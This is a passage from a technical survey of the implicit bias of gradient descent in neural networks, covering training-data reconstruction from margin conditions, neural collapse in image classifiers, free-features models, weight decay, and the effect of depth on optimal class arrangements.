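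Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) extended the method to more classes in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*. They trained two networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images each, and recovered 40 images well from the two-class network and 101 from the ten-class network. They suggest that more images lie near a boundary when there are more classes. They also recovered images from a network trained on 5,000 examples and from a convolutional network trained with weight decay.

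The weight-decay results are weaker evidence for the implicit bias of gradient descent. When training with weight decay converges, the weight-decay term exactly balances the gradient of the loss, so the weights are a sum of gradients at the training examples, whatever the loss function. Buzaglo and colleagues used this to recover data from networks trained with other losses too. Haim and colleagues trained their networks without weight decay, so this balance cannot explain why the networks' weights satisfied the equation.

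Haim and colleagues could not explain why the search converged to real training images, because nothing guarantees that the equation has a unique solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that the equation has infinitely many solutions. In a two-layer ReLU network, the gradient depends linearly on the input as long as the same neurons are active. One can therefore replace an image with two others, shifted from it in opposite directions, and split its coefficient between them so that the sum stays the same. The two replacements can be arbitrarily far from the original if the training images do not span the input space, as is always the case with 500 images of 3,072 pixel values each.

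In experiments on synthetic data and CIFAR images, Refael and colleagues found that recovery got worse as they started the search farther from the range of the real data. They concluded that success depends on prior knowledge, such as the range of pixel values. They also reported that longer training makes networks harder to reconstruct data from, the opposite of what Haim and colleagues found.

Real training images can solve the equation only if the weights are near a KKT point, so recovering those images is good evidence that the weights are near one. A failed recovery is only weak evidence that they are not, because the search may have found one of the many false solutions. A successful recovery also does not show that the margin is close to its maximum, since a KKT point can be far from optimal. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), which uses the KKT conditions to infer which images in a given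 pool were used for training, methods that recover training images work only for training sets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly for simple fully connected networks. Lyu and Li's MNIST network has convolutional layers and was trained on 60,000 images, so it is well outside that range.

### Biases and skip connections

Most networks used in practice are not homogeneous. Many have biases in every layer, and many have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In 2022, Vardi described the implicit bias of such networks as not well understood. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to many of them in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*.

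They require only that a network be nearly homogeneous. If a network's output f is homogeneous of degree M, Euler's theorem gives θ·∇f = Mf. In a nearly homogeneous network, the two sides may differ by an amount that grows no faster than r^(M−1), while the output can grow as r^M. A last-layer bias, for example, grows only in proportion to r, so it matters less and less as the weights grow.

The extra terms make the starting condition stricter. The summed exponential loss has to fall below e^(−p(r)) instead of 1, where p is a polynomial of degree at most M − 1 that limits the departure from homogeneity. From then on, a modified margin,

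(log(1/F) − p(r)) / r^M,

increases and approaches the true normalised margin. The loss and the norm follow the same rates as before, with M in place of L, and the direction of the weights converges. With an additional smoothness condition, the limit is a KKT point, but of a simplified network that keeps only the terms growing as r^M. Any nearly homogeneous network can meet the starting condition at some set of weights if its simplified version can separate the data. This does not guarantee that training will find such weights.

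The result covers networks with biases, residual connections and smooth activations such as GELU, including image classifiers such as ResNets without batch normalisation. If its starting condition holds, it gives a theoretical reason for the margin growth that Lyu and Li saw in networks with biases, at least for two classes and infinitely small steps. Cai and colleagues also prove a version for finite steps of any size, but it requires smooth activations and a loss that is already small compared with one over the step size. Their definition excludes normalisation layers and softmax attention, and therefore the standard transformers used in most large language models.

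### Models that reuse their weights

Some models apply the same weights more times for longer inputs. A linear state space model, for example, reads a sequence one token at a time. At each step, it multiplies its internal state by a matrix A and adds the new token multiplied by B. At the end, it multiplies the state by C to get the output, whose sign gives the class. In a sequence of length l, the first token is multiplied once by B, l − 1 times by A, and once by C, so its contribution to the output has degree l + 1 in the weights.

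In *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training*, Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi (2026) found that the direction of the weights in such models is determined by examples with slowly growing margins, often the shortest ones. In the simplest case, the model has a single weight w and multiplies its latest output by w at each step. An input of 1 then gives a margin of w after one step and w³ after three. At w = 3 the margins are 3 and 27, and the three-step example contributes about a billionth as much to the gradient as the one-step example.

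The margin of a long example does not always grow fast, because the highest-degree terms can cancel. Katzhendler and colleagues illustrate this with w₁ + (w₂ − w₃)², which has degree 2. If all three weights stay equal as they grow, the squared term is zero and the expression grows only in proportion to the weights. They define a margin's effective degree as the power of the norm at which the margin actually grows.

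Gradient descent provably approaches a KKT point of a modified max-margin problem if the loss goes to zero, the direction of the weights converges, and every margin has a whole-number effective degree. In the modified problem, examples with the lowest effective degree must have a margin of at least 1, and the rest need only a nonnegative margin.

Cai and colleagues' starting condition is more restrictive for such models because it forces the effective degree to equal the ordinary degree. Katzhendler and colleagues give an example with a single training sequence where the ordinary degree is 4 but the effective degree is 1, so the condition fails while their own assumptions hold. The effective degree can depend on the starting weights, even for a fixed model and dataset. It can also be a fraction, which their theorem does not cover.

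In small experiments with linear models on synthetic data and MNIST, the assumptions held in many cases. In one experiment, the training examples needed one, three or five steps. The examples with the lowest effective degree ended up with normalised margins well above zero, as the theorem predicts. Practical state space models add nonlinear layers, which this analysis does not cover.

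## 480 image classifiers followed past zero error

Lyu and Li followed the margins of a few convolutional networks. Papyan and colleagues, who named the terminal phase of training, trained 480 networks and studied their features instead. A network's features are the numbers that its last hidden layer computes for an image and passes to the final linear classifier. Late in training, the features of images in the same class gathered towards a single point, and the points for different classes became closer to equally far from their average and from one another. Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse.

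### The training runs

The study covers seven image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (items of clothing), SVHN (house numbers in street photographs), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. Papyan and colleagues used the same number of images for every class in a dataset, for example 5,000 per digit in MNIST and 600 per class in ImageNet. They trained three types of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on each dataset, with depths chosen to suit the difficulty of the task.

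Every run used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, without random alteration of the images. Training took 350 epochs, or 300 on ImageNet. Papyan and colleagues tried 25 learning rates for each pairing of network and dataset, or 10 on ImageNet, for a total of 480 runs. They then kept the run with the lowest test error at the last epoch for each pairing, so the published measurements come from 21 trained networks.

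The terminal phase in this study starts slightly below 100% training accuracy because some images are mislabelled. The thresholds allow 50 mistakes on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 2,400 on the 600,000 ImageNet images, so the ImageNet networks' training error may still have been falling during the terminal phase.

### The four parts of neural collapse

Let h be the feature vector of a training image, μ_c the average of h over class c, and μ_G the average over all classes. The centred class mean is m_c = μ_c − μ_G. The within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all images, and the between-class covariance Σ_B is the average of m_c m_cᵀ over the C classes. The matrix M has the centred means as its columns. W and b are the weights and biases of the last layer, and w_c is the weight vector for class c.

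| Part | Limit | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| NC1: variation within classes vanishes | Σ_W → 0 | Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C |
| NC2: class means form a simplex | ‖m_c‖ − ‖m_k‖ → 0 and cos(m_c, m_k) → −1/(C − 1) | Relative spread of the lengths, spread of the cosines, and average distance of the cosines from −1/(C − 1) |
| NC3: last-layer weights line up with the means | Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0 | Squared norm of this difference |
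| NC4: the network picks the nearest class mean | class with largest w_c·h + b_c → class with smallest ‖h − μ_c‖ | Share of test images on which the two rules disagree |

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which here inverts Σ_B only in the directions in which the class means differ. NC1 therefore compares the scatter within classes with the distances between class means. Papyan and colleagues applied the NC2 measurements to the last layer's weight vectors as well as to the class means. They used test images only for NC4, where they still took the class means from the training set.

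With three classes, the simplex is an equilateral triangle. The centred means add up to zero. If they all have length 1 and the cosine between any two is q, the squared length of their sum is 3 + 6q, which must be zero, so q = −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees. One such triangle has its corners at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). For C classes, the same calculation gives C + C(C − 1)q = 0, so q = −1/(C − 1). No arrangement with equal angles can have a lower cosine, because a squared length cannot be negative. The angle is 96.4 degrees for ten classes and just over 90 degrees for a thousand.

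Suppose the last layer's weight vectors equal the three corners, as NC3 requires up to scale, and the biases are zero. An image whose feature is (1, 0) then gets logits of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so its logit margin is 1.5. By symmetry, the margin is the same for the other two classes. The class with the largest logit also has the nearest mean, because the squared distance from a feature h to m_c is ‖h‖² − 2h·m_c + ‖m_c‖², and only the middle term differs between classes. For instance, a new image with the feature (0.2, 0.9) has logits of 0.20, 0.68 and −0.88, and its feature is at distances of 1.20, 0.70 and 1.90 from the three means.

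If the features of each class scatter around their corner with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions, the NC1 measurement is 0.33. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 0.013. Multiplying all the features by ten changes neither value, and the NC2 and NC3 measurements also don't depend on the scale of the features and weights. Larger logits alone therefore cannot lower any of these measurements.

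Papyan and colleagues found that the measurements fell during training, and that much of the fall came after the terminal phase began. So the networks were still changing in ways other than scale after they had fitted their training data. The paper also proved that if the first two properties hold exactly, a max-margin last layer must have the other two. The margin theorems do not cover the networks in the study, because these had normalisation layers and were trained with weight decay.

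### Test accuracy from zero error to the last epoch

Each cell gives test accuracy in per cent, first at the start of the terminal phase and then at the last epoch.

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 → 99.56 | 99.32 → 99.71 | 99.65 → 99.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.92 → 93.31 | 93.29 → 93.64 | 94.18 → 94.35 |
| SVHN | 93.82 → 94.53 | 94.64 → 95.70 | 95.87 → 95.93 |
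| CIFAR-10 | 87.85 → 88.65 | 88.72 → 89.44 | 91.14 → 91.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.03 → 63.85 | 66.19 → 66.21 | 77.19 → 76.56 |
| STL-10 | 65.15 → 68.00 | 69.99 → 70.24 | 67.79 → 70.81 |
| ImageNet | 47.26 → 50.12 | 65.41 → 64.45 | 65.04 → 62.38 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 cases. The median change was a gain of 0.35 percentage points, or 35 images in a test set of 10,000, and the mean was a gain of 0.50 points. Several changes were much smaller, such as DenseNet's change of five images on CIFAR-10. But ResNet's mistakes on MNIST fell by more than half during the terminal phase.

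The mean depends heavily on three gains of nearly 3 points each, two on STL-10 and one on ImageNet. The three losses occurred in the two most accurate ImageNet networks and the most accurate CIFAR-100 network. The three ImageNet changes average to a loss of 0.25 points. Later training therefore usually helped these networks a little, but it did not help reliably on the harder datasets.

The gains also may not all come from the terminal phase itself. Papyan and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold after one third of training and again after two thirds, or after one half and three quarters on ImageNet. A network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set before about epoch 117 therefore went through both cuts between that point and its final measurement. Smaller steps reduce the random jitter that small batches cause in the weights, and this alone often improves test accuracy. All 480 runs followed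 such a schedule, so no comparison among them separates the effect of the cuts from that of the extra epochs.

Choosing the learning rate by final test error also biases the comparison. Runs that happened to do well at the last epoch were more likely to be in the table, which tends to inflate final accuracy relative to accuracy at the start of the terminal phase. Most pairings had 25 candidate learning rates, so this could account for some of the smallest gains.

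Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain the improvement through margins in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*. They prove an upper bound on test error whose main term is a measure of the network's complexity divided by the margins between pairs of classes. The margins grow without limit as the cross-entropy loss goes to zero, so the bound falls if the complexity measure stays fixed.

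But these are raw margins, which can grow just because the weights get larger, and a class of functions that allows larger weights is correspondingly more complex. The bound therefore supports the explanation only if the margin grows faster than the scale of the network.

Gao and colleagues also found that networks can collapse to the same degree on the training set and still differ widely in test accuracy, depending on which class ends up at which corner of the simplex and how the simplex is rotated. All of them had perfect training accuracy and almost the lowest possible loss.

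### Collapse on images the network has not seen

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) argue in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that neural collapse describes how a network fits its training examples, not how it performs on new ones. They distinguish collapse on the training set from two kinds of collapse on test data. In strong collapse, every new image lands on the point for its most probable class, while in weak collapse it lands on one of the class points, but not necessarily the right one.

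Strong test collapse is unrealistic if it has to hold for training sets of every size, because a network trained on ten images would then make the best possible prediction for every new image. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, but it does not guarantee accuracy, since a network that assigns each image to one of the points at random would also satisfy it. Good accuracy does not require collapse either. Networks that see each training image at most once do not fit their training set, yet they can match the accuracy of networks that do.

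Hui and colleagues tested this on five of the seven datasets, with VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks. They trained for 80,000 steps, about 205 passes through CIFAR-10, until the training loss was below 10^(−5). They then divided the average squared distance of features from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. This ratio usually became small on the training set, with exceptions including VGG on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. On the test set it stayed well above zero in every case.

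In a further experiment, Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Larger training sets gave tighter clusters on test images but looser ones on training images, so the network with the most collapsed training features was not the one that did best on new data. They note that they stopped each run at a training loss of 10^(−6), and that with unlimited training the training clusters might shrink to points at every dataset size. The looser clusters may therefore only mean that training features take longer to collapse on larger datasets.

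Test features do not have to collapse completely for tighter clusters to help. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, bound the probability that an image of class c gets a higher logit for a wrong class k by

1 / (1 + a²/v).

Here v is the variance of class c's features on new images, and a is the distance from the class mean to the boundary between c and k, provided the mean is on the correct side. Both use features rescaled so that the longest has length 1. Adding up the bound over the wrong classes limits the test error. For example, if three equally common classes have means that form an equilateral triangle with corners 0.9 from the centre, each mean is 0.78 from its boundaries. If v then falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound on the test error falls from 28% to 3.2%, although the test features have not collapsed to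 points.

Sakamoto and Sato also use the sizes of the network's weight matrices to bound how much v can differ from the variance on the training set. The bound suggests how training collapse could improve predictions, but doesn't guarantee that it does so in every network. They also show that collapse can happen long after the network fits the training data, with a delay that depends on weight decay. Hui and colleagues had already accepted that better test accuracy goes with less scattered test features. They consider this link almost unavoidable, since widely scattered features lead to erratic predictions, and don't take it as evidence that collapse causes the improvement.

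Networks that learn several tasks in sequence show clearly that collapse on training images need not carry over to other images. In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025), networks trained on new tasks alongside a small store of images from earlier ones. The stored images collapsed as usual, and the last layer classified them perfectly. But many different boundaries can separate a few tight clusters, and the one found in training often misclassified other images from the same old classes. A new linear classifier trained on the same features did much better on the old tasks. The features still separated the classes, but the small, collapsed sample gave the last layer too little information about where the boundaries should go.

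### Using collapsed features for other tasks

A completely collapsed network produces the same features for all images with the same label. Hui and colleagues give the example of merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. If all images in a group have the same features, no classifier using those features can tell the group's five classes apart, so its accuracy on the original ten classes cannot exceed 20%.

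They tested a similar situation by saving networks at different points in training, then retraining them on a finer task. One network learned to tell odd from even digits from 1,000 MNIST images, then learned all ten digits from 500 other images. The second learned to tell vehicles from animals from 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, then learned the eight original classes from another 10,000. In both cases, the saved networks whose training features had collapsed more were less accurate on the finer task.

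This correlation may not be causal, because the more collapsed networks had also trained for longer on the coarse task. The MNIST result is particularly uncertain because its test set had only 100 images and Hui and colleagues reported the best test accuracy over a range of learning rates.

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found that features that appear to have collapsed can still encode classes finer than the training labels. They merged the CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and trained an 18-layer ResNet on the five labels. The NC1 and NC2 measurements fell as expected, but each of the five clusters still contained two smaller ones, one for each original class, even after 1,000 epochs.

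To see how much information was left, Yang and colleagues split each cluster in two with an algorithm that had no access to the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. They used the original labels only to match groups to classes. The classifier reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Complete collapse would have limited accuracy to 50%. The 20% limit in Hui and colleagues' example therefore holds for complete collapse, but real networks can be far from complete collapse even when the usual measurements are small.

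Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that collapse has both a benefit and a cost. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, using a penalty to keep features spread out in the main part of the network, called the encoder. They then added two layers, together called the projector, with frozen weights that encouraged collapse. To measure transfer, they trained a new classifier on each part's features for eight other datasets. To measure detection, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted.

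| Network | Features from | NC1 | Transfer error (%) | Unfamiliar images accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9 | 87.6 |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| ResNet18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 47.7 | 86.2 |
| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.34 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 52.6 | 90.9 |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 63.5 | 83.2 |

In all three networks, the more collapsed features were worse for new tasks and better for recognising unfamiliar images. Tight clusters leave more empty space between classes, where an unfamiliar image is easier to detect. The projector also comes later in the network than the encoder, so its position could also explain the differences. In VGG17, changing the type of normalisation raised the encoder's NC1 from 1.40 to 2.18 and lowered its transfer error from 52.0% to 41.9%, while the error on the original classes hardly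 changed. Both encoder measurements come from the same layer, but the type of normalisation may affect transfer in other ways.

### Preventing collapse

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tested whether collapse improves accuracy by preventing it in an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They measured clustering by dividing the variance within classes by the squared distances between class means. They then subtracted a small multiple of this ratio from the training loss, which rewarded the network for scattered features. The ratio rose through most of training, and the angles between class means moved away from those of a simplex. Averaged over three runs, validation accuracy was the same as in ordinary training.

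In this experiment, the network reached its usual accuracy without collapse, but that accuracy was only about 78%. Han and colleagues trained without random cropping or flipping and used a network designed for larger images. With both changed, accuracy rose to 94%, but the same penalty no longer prevented collapse, and a penalty ten times as strong made training unstable. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether collapse contributes to accuracy in a well-tuned classifier.

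Han and colleagues argue that the flatness of the loss around the final weights matters instead. When they penalised flat solutions on CIFAR-10, validation accuracy fell to about 60%. But their measure of flatness also depends on the scale of the logits. They point out that increasing a collapsed network's last-layer weights can shrink the measure towards zero without changing any prediction. A low value late in training therefore doesn't by itself show that the classifier is better.

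They also trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. The features of the training examples began to cluster during memorisation, before accuracy on new examples rose. This is compatible with Sakamoto and Sato's account, in which accuracy depends on how the features of new examples cluster.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

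Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the 2020 design in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, with about 3,900 runs on smaller networks. They trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with six training algorithms. The table gives final values for a nine-layer ResNet on FashionMNIST, with the change from the start of training in brackets. AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights instead of adding it to the gradient.

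| Algorithm | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.05 (−99.3%) | 0.29 (−63.0%) | 0.35 (−75.1%) |
| Adam | 0.04 (−99.5%) | 0.29 (−63.9%) | 0.29 (−79.5%) |
| AdamW | 0.20 (−97.2%) | 0.54 (−32.4%) | 0.78 (−45.2%) |

Even with stochastic gradient descent, the classes had nearly shrunk to points, but their arrangement was still some way from a simplex. Zhao and colleagues note that in realistic training the measurements usually level off above zero, and that no rigorous threshold separates collapsed networks from uncollapsed ones. Two of their runs, which differed only in momentum, reached almost exactly the same training loss with clearly different NC measurements, so the loss does not measure how far collapse has gone.

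Networks trained by more recent methods can be much less collapsed. Harun and colleagues also trained ordinary versions of their networks with AdamW, label smoothing, and random cropping and flipping. After 100 epochs, NC1 was 0.77 for VGG17, 1.11 for ResNet18 and 2.47 for ViT-Tiny, a small Vision Transformer. These values are only roughly comparable with those on FashionMNIST because the number of classes differs. The networks may not have reached the terminal phase, since random cropping and flipping make it harder to fit every training image.

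A Vision Transformer can come close to collapse on an easier task. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports a small one trained on MNIST with AdamW, first with cross-entropy and then with squared loss. Its NC1 first fell below 0.05 after 400 to 420 epochs and levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021, with NC2 at about 0.05 and a test accuracy of 98.8%. Because the loss changed during training, this run does not show how close to collapse the model would have come with cross-entropy alone.

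At least one kind of variation within a class grows in the terminal phase. *Topological Neural Collapse* (November 2026) describes features by patterns of connection between a network's units, modelled on the connectivity maps of brain imaging. As NC1 fell, these patterns became more varied within each class, and the average patterns of different classes moved farther apart. The number of class-specific inactive units also rose sharply.

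## Why collapsed features are a max-margin solution, and what weight decay changes

Papyan and colleagues proved that once features have collapsed to a simplex, a max-margin last layer lines up with them. Their proof assumes the collapse. To explain why it happens, researchers use a simplified model in which training adjusts the features directly. In this model, the collapsed arrangement has the largest possible margin. The model also helps resolve a mismatch between theory and experiment. The theorems about endlessly growing weights assume no weight decay, but all 480 networks in the 2020 study used it.

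### Features as free variables

The free-features model, usually called the unconstrained features model or layer-peeled model, drops every layer of the network except the last. Each training image has its own feature vector h, and training adjusts these vectors together with the class weight vectors w_k. The logit of class k is w_k·h, with no bias term. A large network can produce almost any features for its training images, so the model leaves out how the network computes them. Because it includes the labels but not the images, it can't predict how a network will classify new images.

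Doubling all the weights and features quadruples the logits, so the model is homogeneous with L = 2, and its normalised margin divides the smallest logit margin by the total squared norm of the weights and features. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, proved that with C classes of n images each, the smallest margin m satisfies

m ≤ (‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) / (2(C − 1)√n),

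where W holds the weight vectors and H the features. The proof has four steps.

1. Subtract the average weight vector from every class's weight vector. All the logits of an image change by the same amount, so its leads stay the same, and ‖W‖² does not grow. The logits of each image now sum to zero.
2. Let z be an image's correct logit, and suppose that it leads each of the others by at least m. The other logits sum to −z, so the C − 1 leads add up to Cz. Therefore Cz is at least (C − 1)m.
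3. The logit z is the product w·h, which is at most ‖w‖‖h‖. That in turn is at most ½(‖w‖²/√n + √n‖h‖²).
4. Combine steps 2 and 3 and add up over all nC images. Each weight vector appears n times in the sum and each feature once, which gives the bound.

A solution reaches the bound only if all these inequalities hold with equality. Step 3 requires each feature vector to equal w/√n, where w is the weight vector of its class, so all images in a class have the same feature vector, which points in the same direction as w. Step 2 requires each image's wrong logits to be equal to one another, and the correct logit to be the same for every image. These class vectors therefore have equal length, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two, so they form the corners of a simplex.

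There is also a more direct reason for the images of a class to share one point. For fixed weight vectors, there is exactly one shortest feature vector that gives an image the required leads over the other classes. Those leads are the same for every image in the class, so the shortest vector is too, and any scatter around it would increase the norm without raising the smallest margin.

With three classes and one image each, weights and features at the corners of the earlier equilateral triangle have a total squared norm of 6 and a margin of 1.5, the largest the bound allows. Putting them on three perpendicular axes instead gives a margin of 1 for the same total squared norm.

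### A square that gradient flow cannot leave

Ji and colleagues applied Lyu and Li's method to training in this model. If the summed cross-entropy loss falls below log 2, gradient flow drives it to zero at least as fast as 1/t. Any direction that the weights and features approach is again a KKT point of the max-margin problem. The result holds without weight decay or a limit on feature size.

As in deep networks, a KKT point need not have the largest margin. Ji and colleagues give an example with four classes and one image each. A simpler version places each class's weight vector and feature vector at the same corner of a square, with corners (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). For each image, the correct class's score is 1 higher than those of the neighbouring classes and 2 higher than that of the opposite class. In a tetrahedron, the simplex for four classes, every lead is 4/3 at the same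 norm, so the square has three quarters of the maximum margin. But if training starts exactly at the square, the gradient only makes the square larger.

The square is unstable, though. If one pair of opposite corners rises out of the plane by an angle φ and the other pair sinks by the same angle, the smallest lead becomes 1 + sin²φ. A tilt of 10 degrees raises it by 3%, and at about 35 degrees the corners form a regular tetrahedron. For small tilts the improvement is proportional to φ², so it doesn't show up in the KKT conditions, which involve only first-order changes.

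Ji and colleagues show that this holds in general. Among all weights and features with a given total norm, those with the lowest loss are collapsed and divide the squared norm equally between W and H. From any other arrangement, a small change at constant norm lowers the loss. Gradient methods usually avoid such points, called strict saddles, so collapse is the expected outcome. However, the theorem on gradient flow guarantees only a KKT direction. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) reports that a 2025 study proved convergence to collapse for a special family of starting weights.

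Ji and colleagues also trained an 18-layer ResNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without weight decay. All their measures of distance from collapse fell over 500 epochs, so real networks can move towards collapse without an explicit limit on their weights.

### Where weight decay stops the growth

Papyan and colleagues set weight decay to 0.0005 for six of their datasets and 0.0001 for ImageNet. With plain gradient descent, weight decay of strength λ is equivalent to adding λ/2 times the squared norm of the weights to the loss. A single weight w and a single example show what this does. Without weight decay, the exponential loss e^(−w) falls towards zero as w grows. With it, training minimises

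e^(−w) + (λ/2)w².

The slope is zero where e^(−w) = λw. For λ = 0.0005, this happens at w ≈ 5.84, where the loss e^(−w) is about 0.003. Without weight decay, gradient flow starting from zero would pass this point at t ≈ 340 and keep going. With weight decay, w stops there because increasing it further would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the loss, so the loss levels off above zero. Dividing λ by 100 lowers this final loss to about 0.00005 but raises w only to 9.9, since w grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/λ.

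These numbers show that, with weight decay, a network's raw margins can rise for a long time after the last training error and then level off. They are not estimates for the 480 networks, which have millions of weights, and we can't use them to determine whether any of those networks had reached its floor after 350 epochs.

Collapsed features are still optimal with weight decay, at least in the free-features model when the penalty applies to both weights and features. The penalty depends only on the total norm, and at any given norm the collapsed arrangement has the lowest loss, so the penalty affects the scale of the best solution but not its shape. For three classes with one image each and λ = 0.0005, the best solution is an equilateral triangle with a logit margin of 8.7 and a loss of 0.0003 per image. If λ is 1 or more, the penalty is so strong that the best solution is zero. Zhao and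 colleagues note that every other critical point of the penalised model is again a strict saddle. With weight decay, the model can therefore collapse exactly at finite weights, rather than only in the limit.

The penalty on features is the least realistic part of this argument. Ordinary weight decay acts on the weights of the earlier layers, which produce the features, and shrinking those weights is not the same as shrinking the features. Ji and colleagues left out the penalty partly for this reason.

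Collapse also occurs with squared loss, which has fixed targets and so a finite minimum. This is further evidence that collapse does not need endless growth. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, found all four parts of neural collapse in three types of network trained with squared loss on five image datasets. They split the loss into one part for the arrangement of the class means and another for the scatter within classes. The first part shrank faster. The class means spread out early, and most of the remaining training drew each image's features towards its class mean.

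### The regularisation path

Weight decay also affects the final direction of the weights. The solutions for all values of λ form the regularisation path. In *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (2004), Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved that for a linear classifier on separable data, the direction of the solution approaches the max-margin direction as λ goes to zero. As training time goes to infinity, gradient descent without weight decay approaches the same direction.

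The proof compares two directions of length 1 whose smallest margins are m₁ and m₂, with m₁ > m₂. When both are scaled to norm r, they have the same penalty. Under the exponential loss, the first has a total loss of at most N e^(−r m₁) on N examples, and the second has a loss of at least e^(−r m₂), so the first is better once r exceeds log N / (m₁ − m₂). With 50,000 examples and margins of 1 and 0.9, this threshold is about 108. As λ goes to zero, the norm of the solution grows past any such threshold, so no direction with less than the maximum margin can remain the best.

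The training points (1, 0) and (0, 2) and the exponential loss from the earlier examples show how quickly this happens. The largest possible normalised margin for these points is 0.894.

| λ | Best weights | Loss | Normalised margin | Angle to max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (2.21, 1.61) | 0.15 | 0.808 | 9.5° |
| 0.0005 | (5.84, 3.52) | 0.0038 | 0.856 | 4.5° |
| 0.000005 | (9.91, 5.59) | 0.000064 | 0.871 | 2.9° |
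| 0.00000005 | (14.16, 7.73) | 0.0000009 | 0.878 | 2.1° |

At λ = 0.0005, the penalised solution's direction is about as good as the one gradient flow reaches at t = 1,000 without weight decay. Gradient flow keeps turning toward the max-margin direction after that, while the penalised solution is fixed. Weight decay therefore keeps the weights finite but leaves the margin short of its maximum.

The penalty determines which margin the solution maximises. Penalising the squared weights maximises the L2 margin, and penalising their absolute values maximises the L1 margin, which AdaBoost also tends to maximise. As with gradient descent, the loss must fall fast enough at large margins, which rules out losses such as 1/m. With a vanishing penalty, the hinge loss does lead to the max-margin solution, because the penalty selects the smallest-norm weights among those with zero hinge loss.

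Rosset and colleagues expected some regularisation to predict better in practice than the max-margin solution at the end of the path, and cited Breiman's boosting experiments. But they had also seen max-margin classifiers predict reasonably well.

This account fits only weight decay that is part of the loss, so AdamW's solutions need not lie on the same path.

### More layers can favour a flatter arrangement

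The free-features model has one weight matrix, but features in a real network usually pass through several layers before the logits. Garrod and colleagues studied a version with L consecutive weight matrices, no activation functions between them and no weight decay. When L = 2 and there are at least six classes, or L ≥ 3 and there are at least four classes, the simplex no longer has the largest margin. It is still a local optimum, so training can end there or at a solution with a larger margin.

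The square and the tetrahedron show why. Suppose the feature matrix and each of the L weight matrices have norm 1. The tetrahedron needs three dimensions, so each matrix has a strength of 1/√3 in each of three directions, with its norm divided equally among them. The square needs only two dimensions, so the strength in each is 1/√2. The final strength is the product of these strengths across all L + 1 matrices, so the tetrahedron's logits shrink faster with depth. But the tetrahedron's smallest lead equals its final strength, while the square's smallest lead is only half of the square's final strength.

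| Weight matrices L | Margin of tetrahedron | Margin of square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.177 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.064 | 0.088 |

With three or more matrices, the square is the better arrangement. Its classes are still closer together in angle, but its logits are larger for the same weights. Garrod and colleagues describe this as trading some ability to tell classes apart for higher confidence. They prove that, as L goes to infinity, the best arrangement puts the classes at equal distances around a circle, however many there are. The proof covers collapsed features of equal length and a restricted set of logit matrices. This circular arrangement is a softmax code, the best arrangement when there are too few dimensions for a simplex.

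Earlier studies had found that the simplex was not optimal in deep models with weight decay, and attributed this to the weight decay. Garrod and colleagues show that depth alone is enough to cause it. Depth also matters early in training, before the logits are large. With one matrix, all directions initially grow at about the same relative rate, and weak ones then catch up. With three matrices, a direction four times as strong as another has twice the relative growth rate, so small initial differences widen and weak directions may never catch up.

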